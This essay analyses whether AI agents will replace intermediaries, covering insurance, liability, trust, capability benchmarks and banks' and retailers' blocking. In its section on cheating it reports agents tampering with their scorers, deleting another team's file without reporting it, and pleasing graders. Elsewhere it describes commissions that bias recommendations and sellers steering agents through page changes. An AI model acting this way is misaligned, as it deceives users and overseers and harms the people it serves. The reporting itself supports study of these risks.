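Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments of $200 each, and errors waste 0.5% of the money. The loss is $1,000, or $1 a payment. An insurer could apparently charge a little more than $1 and cover everyone, but it also needs a reserve for bad years, and investors expect a return on that reserve. Roughly:

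*price per payment = (average yearly loss + r × reserve) / payments per year*

Here *r* is the return investors require, say 8%. If an insurer covers a million of these payments a year and errors are independent, there will be about 5,000 errors a year, and the total will rarely exceed that by more than about 200. A reserve of $42,000 is enough for all but about one year in 700.

Now suppose the agent normally makes no errors, but in one year out of 100 a faulty update wastes half of that year's payments. The average loss is still 0.5%, but all the losses occur in a single year.

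| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss a year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Loss in a bad year | About $1.04 million | $100 million |
| Reserve, beyond $1 million of the price | $42,000 | $99 million |
| Yearly return on the reserve | $3,400 | $7.9 million |
| Price per payment | $1.00 | $8.92 |

The same average loss costs nearly nine times as much to insure. At the average US card fee of 1.81%, the issuing bank collects $3.62 on a $200 purchase, and much of that already goes to rewards and fraud. The bank might be able to pay $1 for agents' errors, but it could not pay $8.92, which is more than the whole fee.

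Shared faults are also much harder to measure. An insurer can estimate a steady error rate of 0.5% to within a twentieth of a percentage point from about 76,000 payments, which a popular agent might make in a day. But it can't tell from any amount of ordinary data whether a disastrous update happens once in 100 years or once in 20, especially when developers replace the underlying model every few months. If it happens once in 20 years, the average loss alone is $5 a payment. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said in 2025 that insurers could handle a $400 million loss at one company, but not 10,000 losses at once from a single agent's failure.

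In the worst case, nobody notices the fault for a year and the loss reaches $100 million. If the developer stopped every payment within a day, the loss would be about $274,000, and cover would be cheap again. Spending limits, delays before large transfers and a reliable off switch therefore do more to make agents insurable than a slightly lower error rate does. They work best for errors that someone notices quickly, but Lena might not discover hers until she arrives at the hotel.

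### How much liability will slow adoption

The history of payment cards suggests that banks can bear losses they would prefer to leave with customers. Congress capped cardholders' liability for unauthorised use at $50 in 1970, and card use grew greatly afterwards. According to Backbase, the card networks later made zero liability the norm. Cards spread for many other reasons too, but refunding victims did not make them unprofitable.

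Making customers bear losses can harm even the banks. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore compared disputes over cash machines in two countries. American banks had to refund a customer unless they could show that she was lying, while British banks found it easier to blame the customer. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because staff who could dismiss complaints became careless. By this argument, the terms of November 2026 weaken banks' incentive to detect agents' errors, although a bank that blocks agents completely has few such errors to detect.

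Britain has since moved towards protecting customers. In October 2024, it began requiring banks to refund up to £85,000 to most people tricked into sending criminals a bank transfer, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. The victims authorised these payments themselves, so regulators can make firms bear losses even when the customer approved the payment. American regulators have been less willing to do so. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued three large banks over fraud on the payment service Zelle in December 2024, then dropped the case three months later.

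Liability rarely decided whether the older technologies succeeded, and it probably did not stop MYCIN. Bitcoin buyers either accepted the risk or left their coins with an exchange. Digital used XCON for work where mistakes were easy to fix.

There are signs that people will use agents before anyone settles who pays for their errors. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* notes that Robinhood launched trading and a credit card for agents in May 2026, and that approved agents can already make card payments through Mastercard. Darwinium, which sells fraud prevention, surveyed 500 fraud and security managers, and 55% had seen legitimate agents acting on customers' accounts (Digital Transactions, 2026). That figure includes managers who had seen only one agent. Sucharita Kodali, a Forrester analyst quoted by Colliander, says most consumers don't know what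 agents are. Kim doubts that the banks' warnings will deter the keenest users, but they are a small group.

How much liability slows the adoption of agents will probably depend on the size and type of payment. For card purchases of a few hundred dollars, liability is mostly an expense that a company can afford to cover to win customers. For bank transfers, it is currently closer to a barrier, because the customer bears the loss and the money may be hard to recover. Few sensible people would let an agent wire a $40,000 house deposit on those terms. In law, medicine and investment advice, a licensed or registered firm is usually still responsible for its software, as the solicitors at Garfield.Law are, so the loss falls on a business that can insure against it.

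A firm that promises refunds becomes an intermediary itself, because it bears risk and gives recourse for a fee. This favours companies with large reserves and existing customers, such as card issuers, banks and the biggest technology companies, over start-ups that have only a good agent. It is a reason to expect reintermediation even where agents take over search and booking.

The most informative event would be a large developer or a second major card issuer promising, in its published terms, to refund purchases that did not match the user's recorded instructions. This has perhaps a two in three chance of happening by the end of 2028, since American Express has already begun and refunding small purchases costs little. A similar promise for bank transfers seems much less likely without pressure from regulators.

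## Judging whether people will let AI agents act for them

Even a guaranteed refund would not persuade everyone to let an agent spend their money. Lena, whose agent booked the wrong weekend, might get her $200 back and still never use the agent again, because she doubts that it can handle dates. Or she might trust its skill but suspect that it prefers hotels that pay its maker a commission. To let an agent act for her, she needs to believe three things:

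- it is able to do the task;
- it is loyal, meaning that it puts her interests ahead of its maker's or a seller's;
- she has recourse if it fails.

People need less trust to take an AI agent's advice than to let it act for them. If the agent only recommends a hotel room, a traveler can check the dates before paying, or ignore the recommendation. Mintel, a market-research firm, gives this as a reason why people who ask AI about their health may still not let it shop for them. But checking the recommendation won't reveal a cheaper hotel that the agent left out.

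She gains by skipping the check if

*value of the time saved > p × L × (1 − r)*

where *p* is the chance of an error that she would have caught, *L* is what the error costs and *r* is the share she expects to recover. Suppose checking takes ten minutes, which she values at $5. On a $200 room, a 2% chance of losing the whole price costs her $4 on average, so she should delegate. A 5% chance costs $10, so she should check unless she expects to recover at least half. On a $40,000 house deposit, even a 0.1% chance costs $40. Checking a large payment takes little longer than checking a small one, so people have good reason to delegate small payments first.

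### Experiments on following algorithms

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested how people react when they see an algorithm make mistakes. In the first of five studies, 361 people predicted business students' success from their applications. Some first practised on 15 students and saw the errors in their own predictions, a statistical model's predictions, or both. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

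The model was more accurate, and 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions across the five studies saw it do better. They were still less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. The test statistics imply a drop of roughly 40 percentage points in the first study. People lost confidence in the model when they saw its errors, but seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves.

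The drop was only about 15 points in the largest study, where 1,036 people ranked US states by their number of air passengers. Their errors were nearly twice the model's, so people may forgive an algorithm more easily when it is much better than they are. However, these participants came from an online job site, while those in the other studies came from a university laboratory, which could also explain the smaller drop.

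A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), found a simple remedy. Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people to predict how 20 high-school students ranked on a mathematics test and told them that a model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

| What people could do with the model's predictions | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| Accept them all unchanged | 32% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 | 73% |
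| Adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |

People who could adjust each of a model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles moved them by less than five on average. In another study, participants were about as willing to use the model when they could change its predictions only slightly as when they could change them more. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) likewise lists a desire for agency first among the causes of that aversion. An agent that fills a shopping basket and asks for one tap before paying offers this kind of limited control. That may be enough to attract users, but checking every purchase uses up some of the time the agent saves.

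Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite tendency. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, then told everyone that another estimate was 163 pounds, one pound from the truth. Some people heard that an algorithm had produced the estimate, and others that it came from earlier participants. Logg and her colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

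*weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)*

On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it came from an algorithm and 30% when it came from other people, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would raise the guess by nine pounds on an algorithm's advice and by six on other people's. The preference for the algorithm was weaker when people chose between it and their own judgement. It was also weaker among national security professionals, who relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

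These findings are compatible. Logg's participants took advice from an algorithm they had not seen make mistakes, and they kept the final say. In Dietvorst's study, choosing the model meant handing over every prediction, yet participants who had not seen it perform chose its predictions more often than their own. People seem willing to use an algorithm at first, but become reluctant when they see it make mistakes or when it leaves them no control.

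Language models' mistakes can be much harder to see. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Shruthi Shekar, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 300 people answers that doctors and a language model had given to medical questions. The participants rated even the model's inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors'. A patient may never learn that a fluent answer was wrong, but a shopper whose AI agent orders the wrong television finds out when it arrives. People who trust AI's advice may therefore lose confidence in AI once they start to delegate tasks to it.

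### What people say and what they do

Surveys find a wide gap between taking advice from AI and delegating to it. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for a shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. The 23% figure matches a poll for Visa that the company's product chief described in *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?* (Forestell, 2026). Other surveys have quite different results, including *From Assistive to Agentic AI* (PYMNTS Intelligence, 2026), another Visa poll that eCommerceNews reported, and a figure that Visa gives to merchants.

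| What the survey measured | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in generative AI to handle payments | 23% | Forestell |
| Comfort with AI spending money without limits | 27% | eCommerceNews |
| Willingness to let agents handle payments | About 33% | Visa |
| Comfort with AI completing a purchase | 38% | eCommerceNews |
| Willingness to delegate both routine and large purchases, among people interested in agents | 49% | PYMNTS Intelligence |
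| Trust in AI to handle payments if Visa secures them | 61% | Forestell |

Oddly, more people in one poll were comfortable with unlimited spending by AI than in another trusted it with payments at all. In the first poll, 60% said they would not let AI spend anything without their approval. A forecaster should not read much into a difference of a few points between such surveys.

The jump from 23% to 61% suggests that many people mainly lack recourse. But the poll that eCommerceNews reported found a much smaller gap, with 36% trusting AI backed by a bank, 35% trusting AI linked to a payment network and 28% trusting independent agents. The smaller gap is probably the safer guide, because the 61% figure helps promote the security that Visa sells.

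Stated reluctance poorly predicts what people will do. In a Pew Research Center survey from September 2007, 75% of American internet users said they disliked giving their card number or personal information online, yet 66% had bought something online, so at least 41% must have shopped online despite that dislike. Online shopping was convenient, card issuers refunded most fraud, and people probably worried less after a few purchases had gone well.

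That comparison is nearly 20 years old, and choosing a success makes reluctance look less important than it is. Shopping by voice is a less encouraging precedent. In 2018 the consultancy OC&C forecast that Americans would spend $40 billion a year by voice by 2022. Later that year, The Information reported that only about 2% of people with Amazon's Alexa assistant had bought anything by voice so far in 2018, and that most of those had not tried again. Speaking an order probably saved little time, and it made products harder to compare.

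Stated interest can mislead too, as when far more people said they might use a robo-adviser than ever did. Visa was too optimistic about agents. According to FinTech Global's *Visa pilots prove secure AI-driven payments are ready for mainstream use*, the company said 2025 would be the last year consumers routinely shopped and checked out unaided. It also expected millions of people to have agents complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season. The first forecast was wrong, at least about checking out. The second is harder to reject, because about 1% of American adults would be enough to meet it, but Wahba describes the season as "more dress rehearsal than debut".

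People may be more willing to buy through an assistant in a shop they already use. Mintel reports that Walmart abandoned ChatGPT's checkout because fewer shoppers completed a purchase there, while Amazon says its own assistant makes shoppers more than 2.5 times as likely to buy. But someone who asks Amazon's assistant about blenders probably already plans to buy one, so the assistant may cause little of that increase.

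### How able the agents are

People are right to be cautious about delegating shopping. Visa (2026) gave 22 AI models 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a television for a customer who at first mentioned only a shop membership and a brand recommended by a relative. The model had to ask about the budget and other needs, then buy a suitable product, or nothing if none fitted. Each model tried each task three times. Overall, the models passed 57.2% of runs, from 28.9% for the worst model to 82.2% for the best. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse scored highest.

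The models bought something in 54% of the failed runs, so about 23% of all runs ended in an unjustified purchase. Some of these products may still have suited the customer, because Visa also failed models that chose well without asking enough questions. Without a score for human shop assistants on the same tasks, it is hard to know how bad the models' 57.2% pass rate is.

The models were also inconsistent. They passed all three attempts at a task only 34.2% of the time, so two in five successful runs were on tasks that the same model failed on another attempt. A shopper whose agent buys one good television therefore learns less about the agent's reliability than she might think.

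An agent can avoid some errors by admitting when it doesn't know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often they guess when they can't answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the firm ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy, but the model guessed on 59% of the questions it did not get right. The October guessing rates were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, though not all the models ran at the same effort setting.

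Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, while another answers only 50 correctly but guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest. The first gives about 24 wrong answers and the second gives two. The second would often be the better agent despite having fewer correct answers, because it could stop and check with the user before paying.

### How often agents cheat

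In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a file another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

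GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the company gives some indication of how often a model cheats. But two other Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs, so users also need to know which model they have.

Even a low rate of cheating matters to someone who delegates often. If an agent cheats on 0.8% of tasks at random, a person who gives it two tasks a week has a 57% chance of at least one case of cheating in a year. The real risk is probably lower, because Gray Swan designed its scenarios to detect cheating and many everyday errands offer little opportunity for it.

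A model that rarely cheats can still serve its user badly. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complains that GPT-6.2 Astra struggles to understand what the user wants and is very good at pleasing AI graders. This is one person's judgement of a new model, but it fits poorly with the 0.8%. Astra also had the highest of the four guessing rates. A single score for trustworthiness would hide such differences.

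Users may not know when the model behind their agent changes. In Visa's test, the five models that cost the most to run passed 67.1% of the time, compared with 50.2% for the five cheapest. A company that moves the agent it offers for free to a cheaper model could make it much less reliable without changing anything the user sees.

### Who pays the agent's maker

An agent that never cheats on a test may still favour its maker. When OpenAI added a checkout to ChatGPT in September 2025, shops paid it a fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed. Suppose a developer earns 2% on sales at partner shops and nothing elsewhere. If a television costs $500 at a partner and $480 at another shop, sending the user to the partner earns the developer $10 and costs the user an extra $20, which she will probably never find out about.

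Such fees also give the developer a reason to encourage purchases when the user would do better to wait. In the poll that eCommerceNews reported, nearly 40% of Americans said AI had led them to buy something they would not normally have considered. Some may have found better products this way, and others may have bought things they didn't need.

Sellers can influence agents too, even if the developer is neutral. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues sent agents built on leading models to a mock online shop. Moving a product on the page changed how often the agents chose it, and small changes to its description could greatly increase the seller's sales.

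Human intermediaries have similar conflicts of interest. The economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson found that American estate agents sold their own houses for about 3.7% more than comparable houses belonging to clients, and kept them on the market longer. Most sellers still hire an agent, perhaps because few know about this difference. Doubts about the loyalty of AI agents may therefore do little to slow their adoption until a scandal makes the conflict obvious.

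### What is different this time

More than a billion people use AI, and many of them started without waiting for a bank, hospital or employer to adopt it. AI companies can offer agents to people who already ask their chatbots for recipes and holiday ideas. By contrast, MYCIN never reached ordinary doctors, and robo-advisers had to persuade strangers to hand over their savings.

The PYMNTS Intelligence survey suggests that familiarity helps only to a point. Among people who use dedicated AI platforms, 19% would trust such a platform to provide an agent, compared with 3% of people who do not use AI tools. The difference may exaggerate the effect of experience, because people who trust AI are more likely to start using it. Years of getting good recipes from AI can also convince someone that it is capable without giving her much evidence about whether it would get her money back.

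Familiarity will probably matter most for routine purchases. Mintel finds that people are more comfortable letting agents restock household goods than buy clothes or beauty products. Forestell expects businesses to delegate before consumers do, because businesses deal with known suppliers under agreed rules. Many clients may still want a human to reassure them about their life savings, however capable the agent is.

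### Signs that advice is turning into delegation

Many companies will call their services agents even when users still make every decision. The table lists behaviour that would help a forecaster distinguish these services from agents that make decisions for their users.

| What to watch | Still close to advice | Closer to delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The user approves each purchase | The agent buys within limits set in advance |
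| Checking | Users often change or reject what the agent proposes | Users approve almost everything within seconds |
| Spending limits | They stay near the price of a week's groceries | They rise as people gain experience |
| After a mistake | The user goes back to buying for herself | She corrects the instructions and delegates again |

OpenAI may soon have some of these figures, since it introduced a Wallet in November that lets agents pay within limits the user sets. Data on how users behave after an agent makes a mistake would be especially informative, because experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that many people will give up on an agent once they see it fail.

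Approval screens may last a long time. Visa's *Earning consumer trust in the age of agentic commerce* found that nearly nine in ten people wanted to see how agents make decisions, and about half said they would stop using agents without that control. But someone who taps "approve" without reading has delegated the decision in practice, even if a survey would count her as unwilling. Delegation may also spread without a large rise in the share of people who trust AI with payments (23%), since Americans took up online shopping while most still disliked typing in a card number.

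## Judging integration costs and blocked access

Someone who trusts an AI agent completely may still find that it can't get into her bank account or her favourite shop. Integration cost is what it costs to connect a technology to existing data, systems, partners and ways of working, and it was probably what stopped the corporate blockchain projects. It consists of four costs:

- teaching the system the task;
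- connecting it to data and software;
- changing how an organisation works;
- getting permission from those who control access.

The older technologies faced different mixtures of these. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Technology | Teaching | Connecting | Changing the organisation | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Very high | High | High | Low |
| Corporate blockchains | Low | Very high | High | High, since partners and rivals had to join |
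| Robo-advisers | Low | Low | Low for start-ups, higher for banks | Low |
| AI agents | Low and falling | Fairly low and falling | High | High at banks and some shops |

### Teaching an agent the task

MYCIN's builders interviewed specialists and wrote down hundreds of rules. A company using an AI agent can skip that work and give it instructions in ordinary English, because the agent's general training already covers what a lease or a refund policy is. The agent still needs local facts, such as which supplier the company no longer trusts.

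*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested how far general training goes by giving agents 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours and cost about $630. Each agent received the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compared its work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good.

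In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Thirteen months later Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3%, or about 99. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

An agent that usually fails can still be worth trying. Suppose a freelancer charges $600, running the agent costs $20 and checking its work costs $60. A company that tries the agent first and hires the freelancer only if it fails will save money if the agent succeeds more than 13% of the time (80/600). At a success rate of 2.5%, the company would lose $65 a project on average. At 41.3%, it would save about $168.

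The index is only indirect evidence about intermediaries. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client or cooperating with a team, and such work takes up much of a mortgage broker's day. The agents also started with every file they needed, so the index does not test whether they could find those files in a company's systems.

### Connecting it to other software

An agent can operate an ordinary website by looking at screenshots and deciding where to click or type, so the site's owner doesn't have to build anything. But *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) points out that the agent can do only what the site's forms allow. For example, a caterer may be willing to negotiate a menu but offer only a contact form online.

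Shared standards let an agent use another company's software directly. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024, gives companies a common way to tell agents what their software can do. A hotel chain might list a "search rooms" function that requires a city and two dates. Any agent that follows the standard can read the list and use the function. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different companies communicate with one another.

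In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) explain how much work a shared standard can save. If each of *n* systems needs its own link to every other, someone has to build and maintain *n(n − 1)/2* links, or 1,225 for 50 systems. With a shared standard, each system connects once, so 50 systems need only 50 links. Earlier corporate software depended on rigid data formats, and the links broke whenever one system changed, but agents can write the connecting code and repair it after a change. Klein and Wieczorek run a company that builds this kind of infrastructure, and their model is theoretical, with no measurements of what companies save.

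Companies have not settled on one standard for agent payments. In early 2026, the trade publication Payments Dive described competing protocols from Visa, Mastercard, a group led by Google, and OpenAI with the payments company Stripe. If 50 shops had to support all four, they would need 200 connections instead of 50. Adam Behrens, whose start-up builds tools for merchants, warned that a shop that invested in one system might have to redo the work within three to six months. Small shops can avoid some of this work by using another intermediary, a gateway company that handles several protocols for them and can enforce rules such as refusing agents' orders over $100.

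Even when connections are cheap, someone still has to check the result. Klein and Wieczorek argue that their predicted savings depend on the cost of checking staying low as tasks involve more companies. If an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, the traveller has to check each booking and whether the dates match. The number of pairs to compare grows from three with three bookings to 45 with ten.

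### Changing how organisations work

Companies have changed more slowly than the technology. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms, and overall use is rising gradually. The figures give every firm equal weight regardless of size, and may include firms that use AI only to draft emails.

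McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. AI may still be saving companies money, because competition can force them to pass the savings on to customers. If every mortgage broker halves both its costs and its fees, brokers' profits may fall even though borrowers are much better off.

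Companies also abandon many AI projects. In a 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, 42% of companies said they had dropped most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. That figure covers AI of every kind, but in June 2025 the research firm Gartner made a prediction about agents specifically. It predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. This is a forecast with a year left to run, though people often quote it as a finding. Even if it comes true, agents may do better than the commercial expert systems that Gill traced, most of which fell out of use within about five years.

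In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain slow adoption by distinguishing between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people and organisations to use those products well. Laboratories can release a new model every few months, but a hospital that wants to use one has to test it, retrain staff, rewrite procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factories gained little from merely replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners rearranged their buildings and workers' jobs around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too.

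Even a very good agent can leave most of the time it takes to approve a mortgage unchanged. If approval takes 40 days and collecting the borrowers' documents accounts for ten of them, an agent that collects everything in an hour cuts the total to about 30 days, because the application still has to wait for a valuation, a title search and an underwriter. To approve loans in a week, the lender would have to run these steps at the same time, which means changing several people's jobs and renegotiating with outside firms.

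The main reply is that agents can do much of the adapting themselves. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could bring on much like a new employee. He thought this might arrive before companies had finished integrating weaker models. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an agent can read a lender's manuals, map its procedures and write the missing software. New firms can also start without old procedures to change, as Garfield.Law did.

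This reply is convincing for work that consists mostly of documents and code, but less so when the delay comes from people who disagree. An agent can draft a new approval process in an afternoon, but the head of compliance may still refuse to sign it. McKinsey's 37% fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, though it was published before Fable 5.2 and so can't show what the newest agents will do. A better test would be how long companies take after buying an agent to use it for most customers. If that time falls from a year to a few weeks, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument will look much weaker.

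Organisations that are slow to adopt agents also don't necessarily hold back their customers. A customer can use her own agent as soon as her bank permits it, even if the bank needs years to reorganise its own work around agents.

### How banks restricted agents

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 22 October that large US banks were finding outside AI agents in customers' accounts. Customers had generally given the agents permission and a password, which broke most banks' rule that people must log in themselves. Morgan Stanley had begun to block outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. New terms that made customers responsible for agents' errors were part of the same effort.

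Mills's sources also described agents that telephoned call centres or appeared to act without instructions. This evidence is weak, because the sources were anonymous and Morgan Stanley's spokesperson said the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. One bank executive also admitted struggling to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent, and a bank that can't tell may mistake an agent that is following instructions for a rogue one.

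Mills reported that most banks either allow read-only access or are moving towards it. With read-only access, an agent can see balances and transactions but can't move money, much like budgeting programs such as Quicken. It could advise Maya that her idle cash would earn more elsewhere, but she couldn't delegate the transfer to it.

Banks have eased similar restrictions before. In 2015 several large US banks intermittently cut off budgeting apps that logged in with customers' passwords. By early 2017 JPMorgan had agreed to share data through an official connection with Intuit, which then owned the budgeting app Mint. In 2025 JPMorgan reached a deal under which Plaid pays for access to customers' data. Banks may treat agents the same way, by approving some of them and charging their makers. But those agreements mainly covered reading data, and letting an agent move money is riskier for a bank.

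The law can also stop a bank from refusing access. Since 2018, European Union rules have required banks to let licensed companies start payments from a customer's account if the customer consents. An agent's maker could get such a licence or work with a company that has one, so European banks are less able to keep agents out.

### How retailers differ

Retailers differ widely in how much access they give AI agents. The table draws on PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) and, for eBay, on Payments Dive.

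| Retailer | How it treats outside agents |
|---|---|
| QVC | Lets them complete purchases |
| Walmart | Lets shoppers choose items in Google's Gemini, where Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket |
| Tapestry, the owner of Coach | Sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout |
| eBay | Has banned agents without explicit permission since February 2026 |
| Amazon | Blocks them while building its own |

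Amazon can refuse agents at less risk than most shops can. PYMNTS found that 59.7% of shoppers' latest AI-assisted purchases still ended on Amazon's own website, whereas agents blocked by a small shop can buy the same kettle elsewhere. Amazon also has a reason to refuse them, because it sold about $56 billion of advertising in 2024 and an agent that goes straight to the best kettle has little use for advertisements. Rothschild and colleagues had warned that businesses that depend on advertising might resist agents that imitate human visitors.

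Amazon gives other reasons for blocking Meta's agent Muse. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's complaints that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at the launch that Muse could not see people's passwords. Amazon also compares agents to food-delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon asked Meta to remove it from Muse, and began blocking the agent on 20 September after Meta declined.

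### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon had already sued to stop another agent, the shopping assistant in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. It filed the suit in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud because Comet did not disclose when it was shopping for someone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts. About a week later an appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, put the order on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on 4 August.

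The ruling depended on who "accessed" Amazon's computers, because the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes how the assistant works:

1. The user asks it to find something on Amazon.
2. Comet, which runs on her own computer, sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers.
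3. The servers send back instructions on where to go next.
4. Her browser follows them and communicates with Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the judges held that the user accessed Amazon's computers and that the assistant was only her tool. They found that a claim under a similar California law was likely to fail for the same reason, and that Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes their view that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". On 10 September the court left the ruling in place.

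Rijo's article overstates the ruling when it concludes that no statute now lets retailers bar agent traffic. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the judges considered only the two computer-crime laws and were assessing Amazon's chances at an early stage of the case. An agent that acts more independently, or whose maker's servers contact the shop directly, could still break those laws. The Ninth Circuit covers only the western states, and courts elsewhere may disagree. It was the first federal appeals court to consider the question, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

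The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to let agents in. Amazon blocked Muse less than seven weeks later, and TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that it also planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. On 21 September, Amazon filed a new version of its complaint against Perplexity, this time relying on contract law. Amazon's customers have agreed to its conditions of use, but Amazon may have to show that Perplexity also agreed to them or induced customers to break them. The case has not produced a final judgment.

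Sites can easily block an agent that identifies itself, which gives its maker a reason to disguise it as a human shopper. But disguising agents strengthens the sites' case for keeping them out. Banks face the same problem, and under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning they would struggle to use the federal hacking law against agents that run on a customer's own computer.

### Open and closed markets for agents

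Rothschild and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, expect agents that deal directly with each other to replace agents that click through websites. For example, a traveller's assistant agent would negotiate with a hotel's service agent. The two might be technically able to discuss anything, but their owners could still restrict which agents they deal with.

Rothschild and colleagues describe an "agentic walled garden", in which one company decides which agents may take part, as Apple does with apps on the iPhone. That company could keep out fraudulent agents and compensate users for mistakes, but it could also charge high fees and favour its own services. In an open "web of agents", any agent could deal with any other, as any browser can open almost any website. That would encourage competition, but companies and governments would first have to agree on standards for finding agents, trusting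 them and keeping them secure.

Suppose a hotel pays a booking platform $30 on a $200 room. In an open market, the traveller's agent could book directly and save the hotel the $30, although someone would still have to handle disputes. In a closed market, the hotel might instead pay $20 to the company that controls the agents. The platform would lose the business in both cases, but in the closed market a new intermediary would replace it.

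Even in an open market, platforms could survive by vetting hotels, selling trip insurance and settling disputes. Rothschild and colleagues expect them to earn less, because an agent can switch between them with almost no effort. So far the technical standards are fairly open, but access is often restricted. Walmart's arrangement with Google combines the two models, since the shopper starts with one company's agent and finishes with another's.

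### What one user can start alone

TradeLens and the new CHESS both needed many firms to join, but an AI agent can be useful to its first user immediately. If it can operate ordinary websites, companies don't need to build anything for it. This is the best reason to think that AI agents will avoid what happened to corporate blockchains.

Blocking weakens that advantage, especially for errands that involve several companies. Suppose 70% of companies allow agents. An agent can then reorder shampoo from a randomly chosen shop 70% of the time. But someone who moves house may want it to deal with a bank, an insurer, an energy supplier and a broadband company. If the four decide independently, the agent can finish the whole job only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The user can deal with the companies that block it herself, so the agent is still useful but saves her less time. Counting companies may understate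 the loss, because those that block agents include the largest American banks and Amazon.

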